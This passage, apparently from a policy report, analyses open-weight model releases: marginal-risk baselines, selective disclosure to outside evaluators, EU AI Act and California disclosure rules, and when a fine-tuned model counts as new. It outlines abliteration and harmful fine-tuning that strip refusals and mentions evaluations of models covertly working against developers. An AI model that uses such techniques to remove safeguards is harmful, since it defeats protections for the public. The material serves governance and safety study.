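an increase of 63%. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so no developer ever has to answer for the sum. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same warning in general terms, and so does OpenAI's study of gpt-oss.

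The baseline for marginal risk can change within weeks as new models come out. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking were released too late for SecureBio to include in its tests of gpt-oss, but OpenAI could use both in its own comparisons. Moonshot showed real restraint in reducing Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skill, but the cuts left the model only just below DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, so the limit was the capability of the strongest rival model already released.

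No existing test is precise enough to enforce a limit on each release that would keep the combined increase small. For ten releases to stay within 10% altogether, each could add no more than about 0.96%. OpenAI's margins of error were several percentage points wide on some tests, and translating a test score into an amount of harm adds far more uncertainty.

A better reply is that the calculation assumes defenders do nothing. If each release raises harm by 5% and defenders then reduce it by 5%, harm after ten releases is (1.05 × 0.95)¹⁰, or about 0.975, times its starting level. Whether defenders keep up is an empirical question, and the answer differs between threats. Browser makers can repair flaws every few weeks, while a laboratory may take years to develop a vaccine.

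The most practical remedy is to combine marginal risk with a limit on total capability that does not rise with the baseline. OpenAI did this in principle by testing gpt-oss against its High threshold as well as against other models. Tse and colleagues also recommend that developers periodically review whether the accumulated increase calls for a different threshold. Neither remedy covers what a government should do once several developers in different countries are close to the limit at the same time.

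### "Someone else will publish it"

A developer can argue that releasing its model adds no risk if a rival is about to release an equally capable one. Suppose two companies have interchangeable models, and releasing either or both would add 10 units of harm a year. Each company expects the other to release its model, so it counts its own marginal risk as zero. Both release their models and harm rises by 10 units a year, but neither company counts itself responsible for any of it.

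Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) applies a version of this argument to American policy, arguing that domestic rules penalising open-weight models would cede leadership in them to other countries. Most capable open-weight models are already Chinese, as Hedlin notes, so an American company that held back a weaker one would deprive criminals of little. This supports releasing models no more dangerous than those already public, but not releasing a more dangerous one because a Chinese company might do so next year.

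The difference between existing and predicted models suggests that marginal risk should be measured only against models people can already get. OpenAI's comparisons followed this rule. Under it, the first company to release in the example has a marginal risk of 10 and the second has a marginal risk of zero, which accurately describes what each added.

Even if the first company correctly predicts that a rival would release anyway, the marginal risk of its own release is lower but not zero. If the rival would have released four months later, the first company's release adds four months of harm, or about 3.3 units, and gives defenders four months less to prepare. AISI regards the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to use the best closed systems to find and repair weaknesses. Both companies would also wait under Shevlane and Dafoe's test of asking what the whole field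 should do, if each could trust the other.

### Which baseline to use

The answer also depends on which world we use for comparison. In the invented example below, the new model has the same effect in every row.

| Situation | Harm per year | What the new release brings it to | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search and ordinary software only | 100 | 112 | 12 |
| The same, plus closed models | 104 | 112 | 8 |
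| The same, plus today's open-weight models | 110 | 112 | 2 |

A developer deciding on a single release cannot remove other companies' models, so it should use the last row, where the difference is 2. A government deciding whether to permit open-weight models at all should use the middle row, where the difference of 8 is the harm from all of them together. If a developer quotes the 2 to that government, the figure is correct but doesn't measure the total harm the government is asking about.

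Another reason to doubt closed models as a baseline is that the best open-weight models trail them by only a few months. If a release counted as safe whenever a closed model could already do as much, nearly every open-weight model would pass on release, however dangerous open and closed models had become.

The comparison also assumes that attackers can use the closed model's full abilities. In biology, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, which the public could not use. OpenAI chose this version to represent the most an attacker might get from o3 through tricks or by breaking a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. If o3's safeguards would have stopped many attackers, the true baseline was lower and the marginal risk of gpt-oss was higher.

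Kapoor and colleagues warn against the opposite mistake of assuming that closed models are safe, since researchers have repeatedly defeated their safeguards. Both points are fair, and which one applies depends on how strong a particular company's safeguards are. In Anthropic's own tests, for example, Claude's safeguards held up against simple techniques that usually defeated GLM-5.3's.

Tse and colleagues conclude that open-weight models need lower risk thresholds than closed ones. They base this on four factors: where people use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after adaptation, and how much harm society can absorb. Publishing the weights increases the risk from the first two, because it makes the model available to every kind of user at once and removes the developer's controls. A level of capability that is tolerable in a closed model may therefore be too dangerous in an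 open-weight one. They don't specify how much lower the threshold should be.

OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed system, as having crossed its High threshold in biology and released it anyway, with safeguards that it could monitor and update. If the open-weight gpt-oss had crossed the same threshold, OpenAI would have had no comparable safeguards to rely on after the release.

Another part of the framework by Tse and colleagues has the opposite effect. It reserves the most intensive evaluation for releases that exceed the closed frontier and recommends only light measures for those well below it. As the frontier rises, a model that would have needed strict testing in 2025 could qualify for light measures in 2027, even if its abilities had not changed. The framework relies on its absolute "red lines", which suspend a release regardless of what else is available, to prevent this.

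### What an outsider would need to see

A claim that a release has low marginal risk depends on the choice of tests, the choice of baseline, the results after adaptation, and the capability level the developer considers too high. If the developer withholds any of these, readers have to take the conclusion on trust. *Guardrails Under Test* points out that developers usually measure safety privately, against their own standards, and need not publish the results. Casper and colleagues add that developers currently have little incentive to be open about how they manage these risks.

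OpenAI disclosed more than most developers, and it let METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, review the method before the release. The review shows which parts of the claim an outsider could examine.

| Part of the claim | What the public can see | What METR could see |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and scores | Descriptions of the tests, with scores before and after adaptation | An early draft, with preliminary results for the closed model o4-mini |
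| Baseline | The comparison models and their scores | The same, once published |
| Harmful training | An outline of the method and data | A detailed description of the data and tasks |
| The adapted model | No weights | Transcripts of o4-mini's tests after harmful training |
| The High threshold | A general definition | No numerical limits |

OpenAI was right to keep the adapted weights and detailed training data from the public. It argued that publishing an outline of its method gave attackers too little help to outweigh the benefit of openness. That argument seems correct, since anyone able to train at that scale would already know the general approach.

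The undisclosed threshold is harder to defend. METR had learned that o3 already surpassed human experts on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which asks models to find errors in laboratory procedures, so this test alone might decide whether a model counted as High. When METR asked for clear criteria, OpenAI first replied that it made a "holistic" judgement, and later that it had internal thresholds fixed in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. gpt-oss scored below the experts on ProtocolQA, but readers cannot tell how close to their score it would have had to come for OpenAI to withhold it.

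METR made 17 recommendations and thought that OpenAI had at least partly addressed the six most urgent. OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated the models' performance, and added training aimed at the skill ProtocolQA measures. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, but METR's table adds up to eight.

OpenAI limited the review to suggestions that the company could carry out within 14 working days and excluded the question of whether to release the weights. METR also did not examine what might happen if a better-funded organisation, such as a biology start-up, retrained the model extensively for good reasons and published the result. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the early draft and the published paper, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

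An outside assessor could have checked the claim more fully by running the adapted model on tests of its own choosing, giving a rival open-weight model the same training, and comparing both with a threshold that OpenAI had fixed beforehand. None of this would have required making the adapted weights or the harmful training data public. If the scores, baselines and threshold had been published, others could have judged whether the assessor's conclusion followed.

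## Disclosure to some audiences and not to others

When METR reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, OpenAI gave METR a detailed description of the harmful training data but withheld that description from the public. This was selective disclosure, which means giving information to chosen recipients, usually on condition that they keep it confidential, and withholding it from everyone else.

Staged release differs from selective disclosure because it gradually gives people access to the model itself. A developer may start with a small group of users or, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, with a weaker version. The two practices can overlap, since anyone who tries a model early also learns what it can do. But a staged release of an open-weight model ends with everyone able to download the weights, while a developer can limit a disclosure to chosen audiences for years.

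### Why it might settle the conflict

If a developer can send a sensitive fact only to security teams, it seems to get the benefits of publishing without the risks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) applies this reasoning to closed models. The company wants to be publicly accountable, but some information about its safety work could help malicious people, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows this information to outside evaluators, who publish their conclusions.

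The break-even calculation for public disclosure can be extended to cover this. In that example, publishing an item about an open-weight model raised harm from 100 units to 108, because attackers gained 20% and defenders prevented only 10%. Suppose the developer instead sends the item to a few security teams, who between them can prevent 8% of the harm. If nobody leaks it, harm falls to 92. If somebody does, harm rises to about 108, as if the developer had published it. With a chance *q* of a leak, the expected harm is

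92 + 16*q*,

which is below 100 as long as *q* is below one half.

The chance of a leak, *q*, grows with the number of recipients. If each of *n* recipients independently has a 2% chance of leaking, then *q* = 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which exceeds one half once there are 35 recipients. The 2% figure is invented, but there is a real limit to how many recipients can keep a secret. A developer can share one with 20 security teams, but sharing it with 10,000 downstream developers amounts to publishing it.

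### What the EU AI Act gives to whom

Article 53 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare different information for different recipients. Part of this duty does not apply to a model released under a free and open-source licence if its weights, architecture and information on its use are public, unless the model poses systemic risk.

| Recipient | What the developer must provide | Does the duty apply to an open-source model without systemic risk? |
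|---|---|---|
| The AI Office and national authorities, on request | The training process and main design choices, the data and how the developer cleaned and filtered it, the computing power and energy used, and test results | No |
| Firms that build on the model | What the model can and cannot do, how to integrate it, its architecture and size, and the type, origin and preparation of its data | No |
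| The public | A summary of the content used for training | Yes |

The developer must also have a policy for complying with copyright law, even when the exemption applies. If a model poses systemic risk, all three rows apply whatever its licence. The developer must then also assess and reduce those risks, protect the model against theft or tampering, and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

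Article 78 protects the information the authorities receive. Officials and anyone else involved in applying the Act must respect trade secrets, including source code. They may ask only for information they strictly need, and must store it securely and delete it once they no longer need it. The developer cannot refuse to give the AI Office a document merely because it contains a trade secret, but it can leave trade secrets out of what it gives to other firms.

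Such gaps also affect people outside the firm that builds on the model, as Punzi and colleagues illustrate with the recruitment example. The firm must explain its tool to the employer who uses it, and a rejected applicant may have a right to a meaningful explanation of the decision. If the original developer leaves something out, the employer finds it harder to supervise the tool, and the applicant may get a worse explanation.

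### Are open weights a substitute for information?

The weights and the code for running them already show the model's size and architecture, so the open-source exemption makes sense for those details. It makes less sense for the origin and filtering of the training data, because the weights and code don't show either.

The Act's legislators acknowledged in a recital, a passage explaining the law's purpose, that an open-source release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data, so the developer must still publish a summary of it. But the summary is meant mainly to help copyright holders and others with legal rights in the data, and a medical firm may not learn from it which subjects a filter removed.

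Suppose the triage firm is choosing between two equally good models, one closed and one open model that qualifies for the exemption. The closed model's developer must tell the firm about the type, origin and preparation of its data, as far as trade secrets allow. The open model's developer need only publish the summary. The firm can test the open model more thoroughly, but its tests may miss a gap in the model's knowledge of rare infections. The law therefore entitles the firm to less information about the data if it chooses the open model, whose developer has no control over it after release.

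One argument for the exemption is that a university group that posts a small model may have no lawyer and no income from it, and might not release the model at all if it had to write a full technical file for regulators. This is a fair reason to excuse the group from giving the file to the AI Office, which can test a public model itself and has less reason to worry about models without systemic risk. It is a weaker reason to excuse the group from disclosing the few facts about data that downstream firms need. The group already has to write a public summary, and adding a paragraph on filtering would take about the same effort however many firms read it.

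The exemption does not cover every open-weight model. A licence that restricts what people may do with the model, such as Meta's Llama licence, probably does not qualify as free and open-source. A developer who releases a model under such a licence would therefore still have to give information to both regulators and downstream firms.

### California's SB 53 and the rules for redactions

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, also requires developers to disclose different information to different recipients, but it has no exemption for open weights. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that gpt-oss-120b was trained with about a twentieth of that, so the law does not require the developer of such a model to publish a report on it.

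A developer that releases a model above the limit must publish a report covering matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their plan for managing catastrophic risks and, for each new model, a summary of their risk assessments. Developers report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the largest also send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The public cannot obtain these reports under the state's public records law.

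A developer may redact the documents it publishes if necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. In the published version, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction permits. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

The required description helps readers understand much more about a redaction. Suppose a developer removes a table showing how often its data filter missed documents on each of twelve biological topics. If the developer describes the table and explains that the figures would show attackers which topics the model still knows about, readers can tell that it measured the misses and can judge whether the reason is plausible. They could do neither if the developer said only that it had removed confidential information.

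Under SB 53, developers can make redactions without advance approval. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, and the unredacted copy would be evidence. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should discourage developers from redacting so much that the remaining text is misleading. California's separate law on training data has no provision for redacting trade secrets, which is one of the difficulties in *xAI v. Bonta* that SB 53 avoids.

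### How companies choose their recipients

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 is the example closest to the problem of open weights. Tse and colleagues say that vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings because it could be used for both attack and defence. Z.ai then widened access and offered the model through an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations and preparations for release. This was mainly a staged release, since the partners were able to use the model, but they also learned how well it could hack before attackers could download it.

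Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further in sharing information about their closed models. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR employees access to its internal systems, similar to the access its own staff have. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the company cannot veto what they publish, though it can require redactions.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors. Apollo Research is investigating whether models might covertly work against their developers, METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce is reviewing the company's own tests. Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some.

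The terms of OpenAI's pilots with Apollo Research and Transluce differ. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months with limited access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work by staff whom OpenAI must approve. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further conditions of Apollo's agreement.

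| Arrangement | What the company can keep out of the published report | What the assessor can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether important findings depended on it |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions limit its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
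| OpenAI and Transluce | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Apollo also cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce will send its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one group with authority over the company will see the results on internal models.

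Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's pilot, and that this could prevent the group from reaching a definite finding.

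### Can the public rely on what a few people have seen?

The first major report under Anthropic's new terms shows how much readers may have to take on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

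Two weeks earlier, under older terms, Anthropic had the right to veto an entire METR review but redacted nothing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of that report. The later team had much deeper access, so it saw more that Anthropic wanted to keep secret. Giving an assessor more access can therefore increase the share of its evidence that the public never sees.

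Readers could not check the evidence, but they did learn that METR, which had seen it, disagreed with the company. Anthropic's public report in August had said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

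In November, a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads the company's British and Irish operations, replied on 4 December that it could provide neither the unredacted report nor the missing information. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Anthropic chose who could see the evidence, and refused to show elected representatives what it had shown a non-profit. By contrast, the AI Act itself names the AI Office as a recipient.

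In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises a more fundamental objection to relying on chosen assessors. An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Cotra argues that safety standards cannot develop from opaque judgements. METR's experience supports this, since much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about how to combine it.

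The objection is weaker for information that leaves less to interpret. If an assessor reports that 40% of the questions in a public medical exam appear in an open-weight model's training data, readers need to trust the assessor's honesty and competence but not much else. Selective disclosure works well for checks like this, but less well when the assessor must decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, because readers would want to see the reasoning.

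Having two assessors answer the same question separately would help with both kinds. If they saw the same evidence and published whether they agreed, readers could learn how much the conclusion depended on the assessor without seeing the evidence. OpenAI's four assessors mostly have different questions, so readers will learn little about this from comparing their answers.

### Who gets chosen

A developer that picks its own recipients will tend to pick organisations it knows and trusts. METR works inside Anthropic and has agreed to assess OpenAI. Earlier in 2026 it tested models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This experience makes METR better at the work, but what METR tends to miss could affect what the public hears about several companies. An assessor that depends on future access may also hesitate to criticise the company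 that grants it.

OpenAI can reject members of Transluce's team over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. These are reasonable concerns, but a company could use them to exclude a critic. Transluce has some protection because it accepts no payment for the pilot and can take disputes to OpenAI's executives or the board's safety committee. A government or professional body could offer more protection by keeping a list of qualified assessors that developers must choose from.

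Access alone is also not enough. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said the evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Repeatable tests are especially useful for open-weight models because, once an assessor publishes a test, any university with enough hardware can run it on the released weights, even if the developer would not have chosen that university.

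Sending security warnings only to selected recipients can leave small organisations exposed. Suppose GLM-5.3 had been good at exploiting a flaw in a widely used program maintained by two volunteers. A large software company among Z.ai's partners could have repaired its own products, while the volunteers learned of the danger at the same time as attackers. Tse and colleagues do not name the partners or describe how Z.ai chose them.

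Warning large firms early still often makes sense, because their automatic updates protect customers who never see the warning. The developer should therefore choose partners by how many people their repairs will reach, which would include the two volunteers.

### Secrets leak from recipients too

Each recipient of a secret is another place from which someone can steal it. METR (2026) reported two security incidents of its own. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information, but it regarded both as near misses and increased its spending on security.

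A developer can reduce this risk by letting assessors examine information without taking a copy away. Anthropic provides company equipment and workspace to METR's staff, and OpenAI provides devices and office space to Transluce's team. OpenAI's rules for its assessors also include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

On-site reading is less useful to security teams, who need to take the warning back to their own systems. But a warning becomes less dangerous as they act on it. If a list of flaws leaks a month after the affected companies have fixed them, attackers can use it only against people who have not installed the fixes. A fine-tuning recipe keeps working as long as the weights are in circulation, so the same chance of a leak is much easier to accept for the list than for the recipe.

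### Nobody can vet the users of a downloadable model

The customers of a closed model have accounts, so the developer can send confidential details to the firms it trusts. The developer of an open-weight model usually cannot vet or contact its users because it does not know who they are.

Honest users may never hear of a warning that the developer sends only to firms it knows. If 10,000 firms have adapted a model and 500 have registered with the developer, a confidential warning to the registered firms misses the other 95%.

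Hosting platforms could narrow this gap. Tse and colleagues see them as the natural place to check users' identities once the original developer has lost control. A platform could also verify a hospital that wants confidential documentation, though it could not stop others from getting the weights elsewhere. This would help firms that come forward and have time for a check, but not the many small developers who download a copy from another site or adapt a version that someone else has already altered.

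Registration is therefore a useful addition to publishing the information that honest users need, but a poor replacement for it. The original developer can still give confidential information to a small number of assessors, security teams and regulators, because it can choose them without knowing who has downloaded the model.

### Six items and five audiences

The table applies these considerations to a capable open-weight model. Its entries are judgements about what a developer should provide, not a summary of what the law requires.

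| Item | Everyone | Downstream developers | Security and biosecurity teams | Independent assessors | Government authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults in ordinary use | Yes: anyone may be using the model | Yes: they must check their own versions | Yes, early if attackers could exploit the fault: repairs take time | Yes, with the developer's notes: they can look for related faults | Yes, at once if serious: they can warn hospitals or schools |
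| Broad make-up of the training data | Yes: rivals learn little, and authors learn where to ask further | Yes: it helps them choose a model and plan tests | Public version: their repairs do not depend on more | Full records: they can check for overlap with test questions | Full records on request: they can check that the summary is true |
| Detailed filtering rules | No, only subjects and overall error rates: details show where knowledge survived | Public version: it is enough to warn them of gaps | Parts in their own field: specialists can spot missing terms | Yes: they cannot judge a filter without its rules | Yes, to specialist staff: they can compare developers |
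| Records of harmful fine-tuning | Outline only: the rest would save attackers many failed attempts | Outline only: honest adaptation does not need the recipe | Results only: they prepare for what the model can do | Yes, on site: they must judge whether the developer tried hard enough | Yes, to a secure testing body: it can repeat the training |
| Safety test scores and risk thresholds | Yes: nobody can check a claim of low risk without them | Yes, with the settings: they can repeat the tests after fine-tuning | Yes, before the weights: they can prepare | Yes, with transcripts: a score can hide a faulty test | Yes, before the weights: nobody can recall them later |
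| Training code and exact data selection | No: rivals could copy costly work | No: few could afford to retrain the model | No: their repairs do not depend on it | Relevant parts, on site: they may need to trace a fault | For a specific inquiry: each copy adds a chance of a leak |

In this table, downstream developers receive no secret information, because there are too many of them and the original developer doesn't know most of them. Anything they need therefore has to be safe to publish. That includes the settings for safety tests in their column, which should be public except for any test questions that would help an attacker.

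The entry for biosecurity teams and filtering rules is the most doubtful. A specialist who sees the word list might notice that it omits a dangerous technique, but a note pointing out the omission would be as sensitive as the list. The developer could start with two or three specialists on site and show the list to more people only if the first ones found serious omissions.

Some of the refusals can also be temporary. A filter's word list becomes less sensitive once the developer stops using the filter, and the commercial value of training code falls as methods improve. When it releases the weights, a developer could publish a date for reconsidering each refusal. Records of harmful fine-tuning would need a much later date than the others.

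## Who must disclose once a model has been adapted

Many people run versions of a model that someone other than its developer has altered, so they remain uninformed even if the developer publishes everything useful about the original. The developer's safety scores apply to the weights it released. Once the triage firm has fine-tuned those weights, the scores may no longer hold, and only the firm knows what it changed.

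The law therefore has to define when an adapted model becomes a new one, with a new party responsible for describing it. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) conclude that there is no objective point, so where to draw the line is a policy choice.

### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places its duties on a model's "provider", broadly whoever develops the model and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The Act recognises that people may fine-tune a model into a new one, but does not specify when they become its provider. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification took more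 than a third of the computation used to train the original.

For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁴. A fine-tuning run of 10²⁰ operations is 20,000 times smaller than that, so whoever runs it does not become a provider under this test, even if the run removes every safeguard.

Training takes about 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. Fine-tuning all the weights leaves *N* the same, so the modifier crosses the threshold only by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For a model with 100 billion weights that uses all of them on every token and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, the threshold is about 3.3 trillion tokens. The run of 10²⁰ operations covers about 170 million.

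People can remove a model's refusals with little or no training. In a technique called abliteration, they find the small part of the model's internals that determines whether it refuses, and disable it.

The Commission reasons that a modification above the threshold will probably change the model noticeably, use enough data to raise copyright questions, and alter the model's risks in ways the original developer could not foresee. It made the threshold relative because the same fine-tuning takes more computation on a larger model. But a relative threshold also treats the same modification differently depending on how much data the original model was trained on. If two models are the same size, but one was trained on 2 trillion tokens and the other on 20 trillion, a firm that trains both on another trillion tokens becomes a provider only of the first.

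If the modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computation was used to train the original model, the threshold becomes a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. If the model in the example is an ordinary one and its developer keeps the total secret, the threshold may drop from 2 × 10²⁴ to about 3.3 × 10²², a sixtieth of what it was. A downstream firm could then acquire legal duties because the original developer did not disclose its training computation.

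A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification, including any new training data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the law presumes that the adapted one does too, so the modifier also takes on the extra duties for such models.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications reach the threshold today. Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and that the guidelines are not legally binding. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) does not list the one-third rule among the changes that a July 2026 amendment made to the Act. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that the Commission planned to review its computation thresholds, so they could still change.

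### Who answers for smaller changes

In *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), Orrick reads the guidelines as implying that when a modification falls below the threshold, the original provider remains responsible for compliance, even though it did not make the change. The developer of an open-weight model may never learn of the change. If its model qualifies for the open-source exemption, it does not have to give downstream firms any documentation. As a result, it may be nobody's duty to document a stripped copy. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) similarly warns that the Act's unclear definitions leave it uncertain whether some modified models are regulated at all.

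Orrick sees an exception for a modifier who markets the adapted model under its own name or trademark. People who share adapted models usually rename them, so reading this exception broadly would make thousands of them providers, which is hard to reconcile with "exceptional circumstances". The Act also covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free, so it may not apply to hobbyists at all.

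Other parts of the Act depend on what a system is for, regardless of how much computation went into it. The July amendment bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Mayer Brown, it is illegal to put such a system on the EU market for that purpose or without reasonable safety measures, and providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Training an image model on one woman's photographs takes very little computation, but anyone who markets the result as a tool for making such images falls under the ban.

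CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a firm can take on new duties by repurposing a low-risk system for a high-risk area. The triage firm would probably count as the provider of a high-risk system however lightly it fine-tuned the model, though the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. These rules cover finished tools with a stated purpose, so they do little about a general-purpose chatbot model that someone modifies to remove its refusals and posts online.

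### What a test of behaviour would require

A rule based on changed behaviour could cover the stripped chatbot. Other EU product laws already classify changes by their effects. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that, under the Machinery Regulation, an unplanned change counts as substantial if it affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.

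Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two ways to estimate how much adaptation changes an AI model's behaviour. Evaluators can run the original and adapted versions through the same tests and compare either their overall abilities or their individual answers. Comparing individual answers can reveal changes that don't show up in the totals. For example, two models that each get 80 out of 100 questions right could differ on as many as 40 of them. The other approach, which needs fewer resources, is to predict the change from the fine-tuning method, the amount of data or the amount of computation. The one-third rule is a prediction of this kind, and they recommend experiments to find out how well such measures work.

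Abliteration may sharply reduce a model's refusals while leaving its general knowledge intact, so a test of general knowledge could miss the change. A behavioural rule would need tests of refusals and dangerous skills, run with the same settings on the original and adapted models and repeated enough times to rule out chance.

A disclosure rule would also need a threshold, and measuring how much a model has changed does not set one. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) gives an example in which fine-tuning cut the rate at which a model recommended urgent care from 29.0% to 10.8%, which would be alarming in a triage tool. But the AI Act's definition of a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system contains no numerical limit, so whether the system needs a new assessment remains a legal judgement.

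A rule based on a model's behaviour would also cover developers who mean no harm, since even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can weaken safeguards. If a rise of ten percentage points in harmful replies counted as creating a new model, a company that adapted a model into a school tutor could become a provider without realising it. That may be the right result, since schools need to know that the safeguards are weaker, but it is only fair if small firms can afford to run the tests.

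American regulation of medical devices suggests a way to limit the burden. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) describes how the Food and Drug Administration can approve a device together with a plan for changing it later. Retraining that follows the plan and meets criteria fixed in advance needs no new application. An original developer could publish a set of tests, its own scores and the range within which an adapted model counts as essentially the same. A modifier whose model stayed within that range would only have to publish the new scores. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that anyone can currently predict how fine-tuning will change a model, but this scheme relies on measurements taken afterwards.

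Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose combining a computation threshold with a review of whether the modification creates or increases a risk. The combination is better than either test alone, because computation is easy to check and the review can catch a small but dangerous change. It would also be harder to evade. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) warns that firms might get the same effect by adjusting a model's prompts instead of fine-tuning it, then argue that they had not substantially modified it. A review of the result would cover both methods.

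### California's test covers far more people

California's AB 2013, the training-data law at issue in *xAI v. Bonta*, has no computation threshold. It applies to anyone who "substantially modifies" a generative AI system for public use. Under the statute, an update is substantial if it "materially changes" how the system functions or performs, and fine-tuning or retraining can be the cause of the change. The most natural reading is that even a short fine-tuning run counts if it makes a material difference, though the law does not define "materially".

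The table applies the tests to four invented cases. The California entries assume that the modifier offers the result to the public there.

| Adaptation | EU one-third rule | California's AB 2013 | A behavioural test that includes refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone disables a model's refusals without further training | Not a new provider | Probably covered | New model |
| A firm fine-tunes a model on 20,000 medical cases | Not a new provider | Probably covered | Depends on the results |
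| A company trains a model on half as many Japanese tokens as its original training used | New provider | Covered | Probably a new model |
| An engineer makes a model run faster without changing its answers | Not a new provider | Probably not covered, unless speed counts as performance | Same model |

California's law covers the stripped model in the first row, but it requires a summary of training data, and someone who disables refusals without training has almost no data to summarise. Users and platforms need to know that the model no longer refuses, which is not among the twelve items the law requires.

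The law is more useful for the medical model, because the firm would have to state where its cases came from and whether they contain personal information. But AB 2013 requires a developer to describe the data that it used itself, so the firm could reasonably describe its 20,000 cases and refer readers to the original developer for the rest. If the original developer's summary is vague, the firm's customers will learn little about the rest of the training data.

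### How information gets lost on the way down

A licence is the most formal way to pass conditions from a model to its adapted versions. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes that anyone who redistributes a model derived from Llama 3.1 must follow Meta's rules on naming, attribution and acceptable use. Anyone adapting a model has to check its particular licence, since even models in the same family can have different terms. Alibaba released three sizes of Qwen2.5 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but a smaller one under a licence for non-commercial use.

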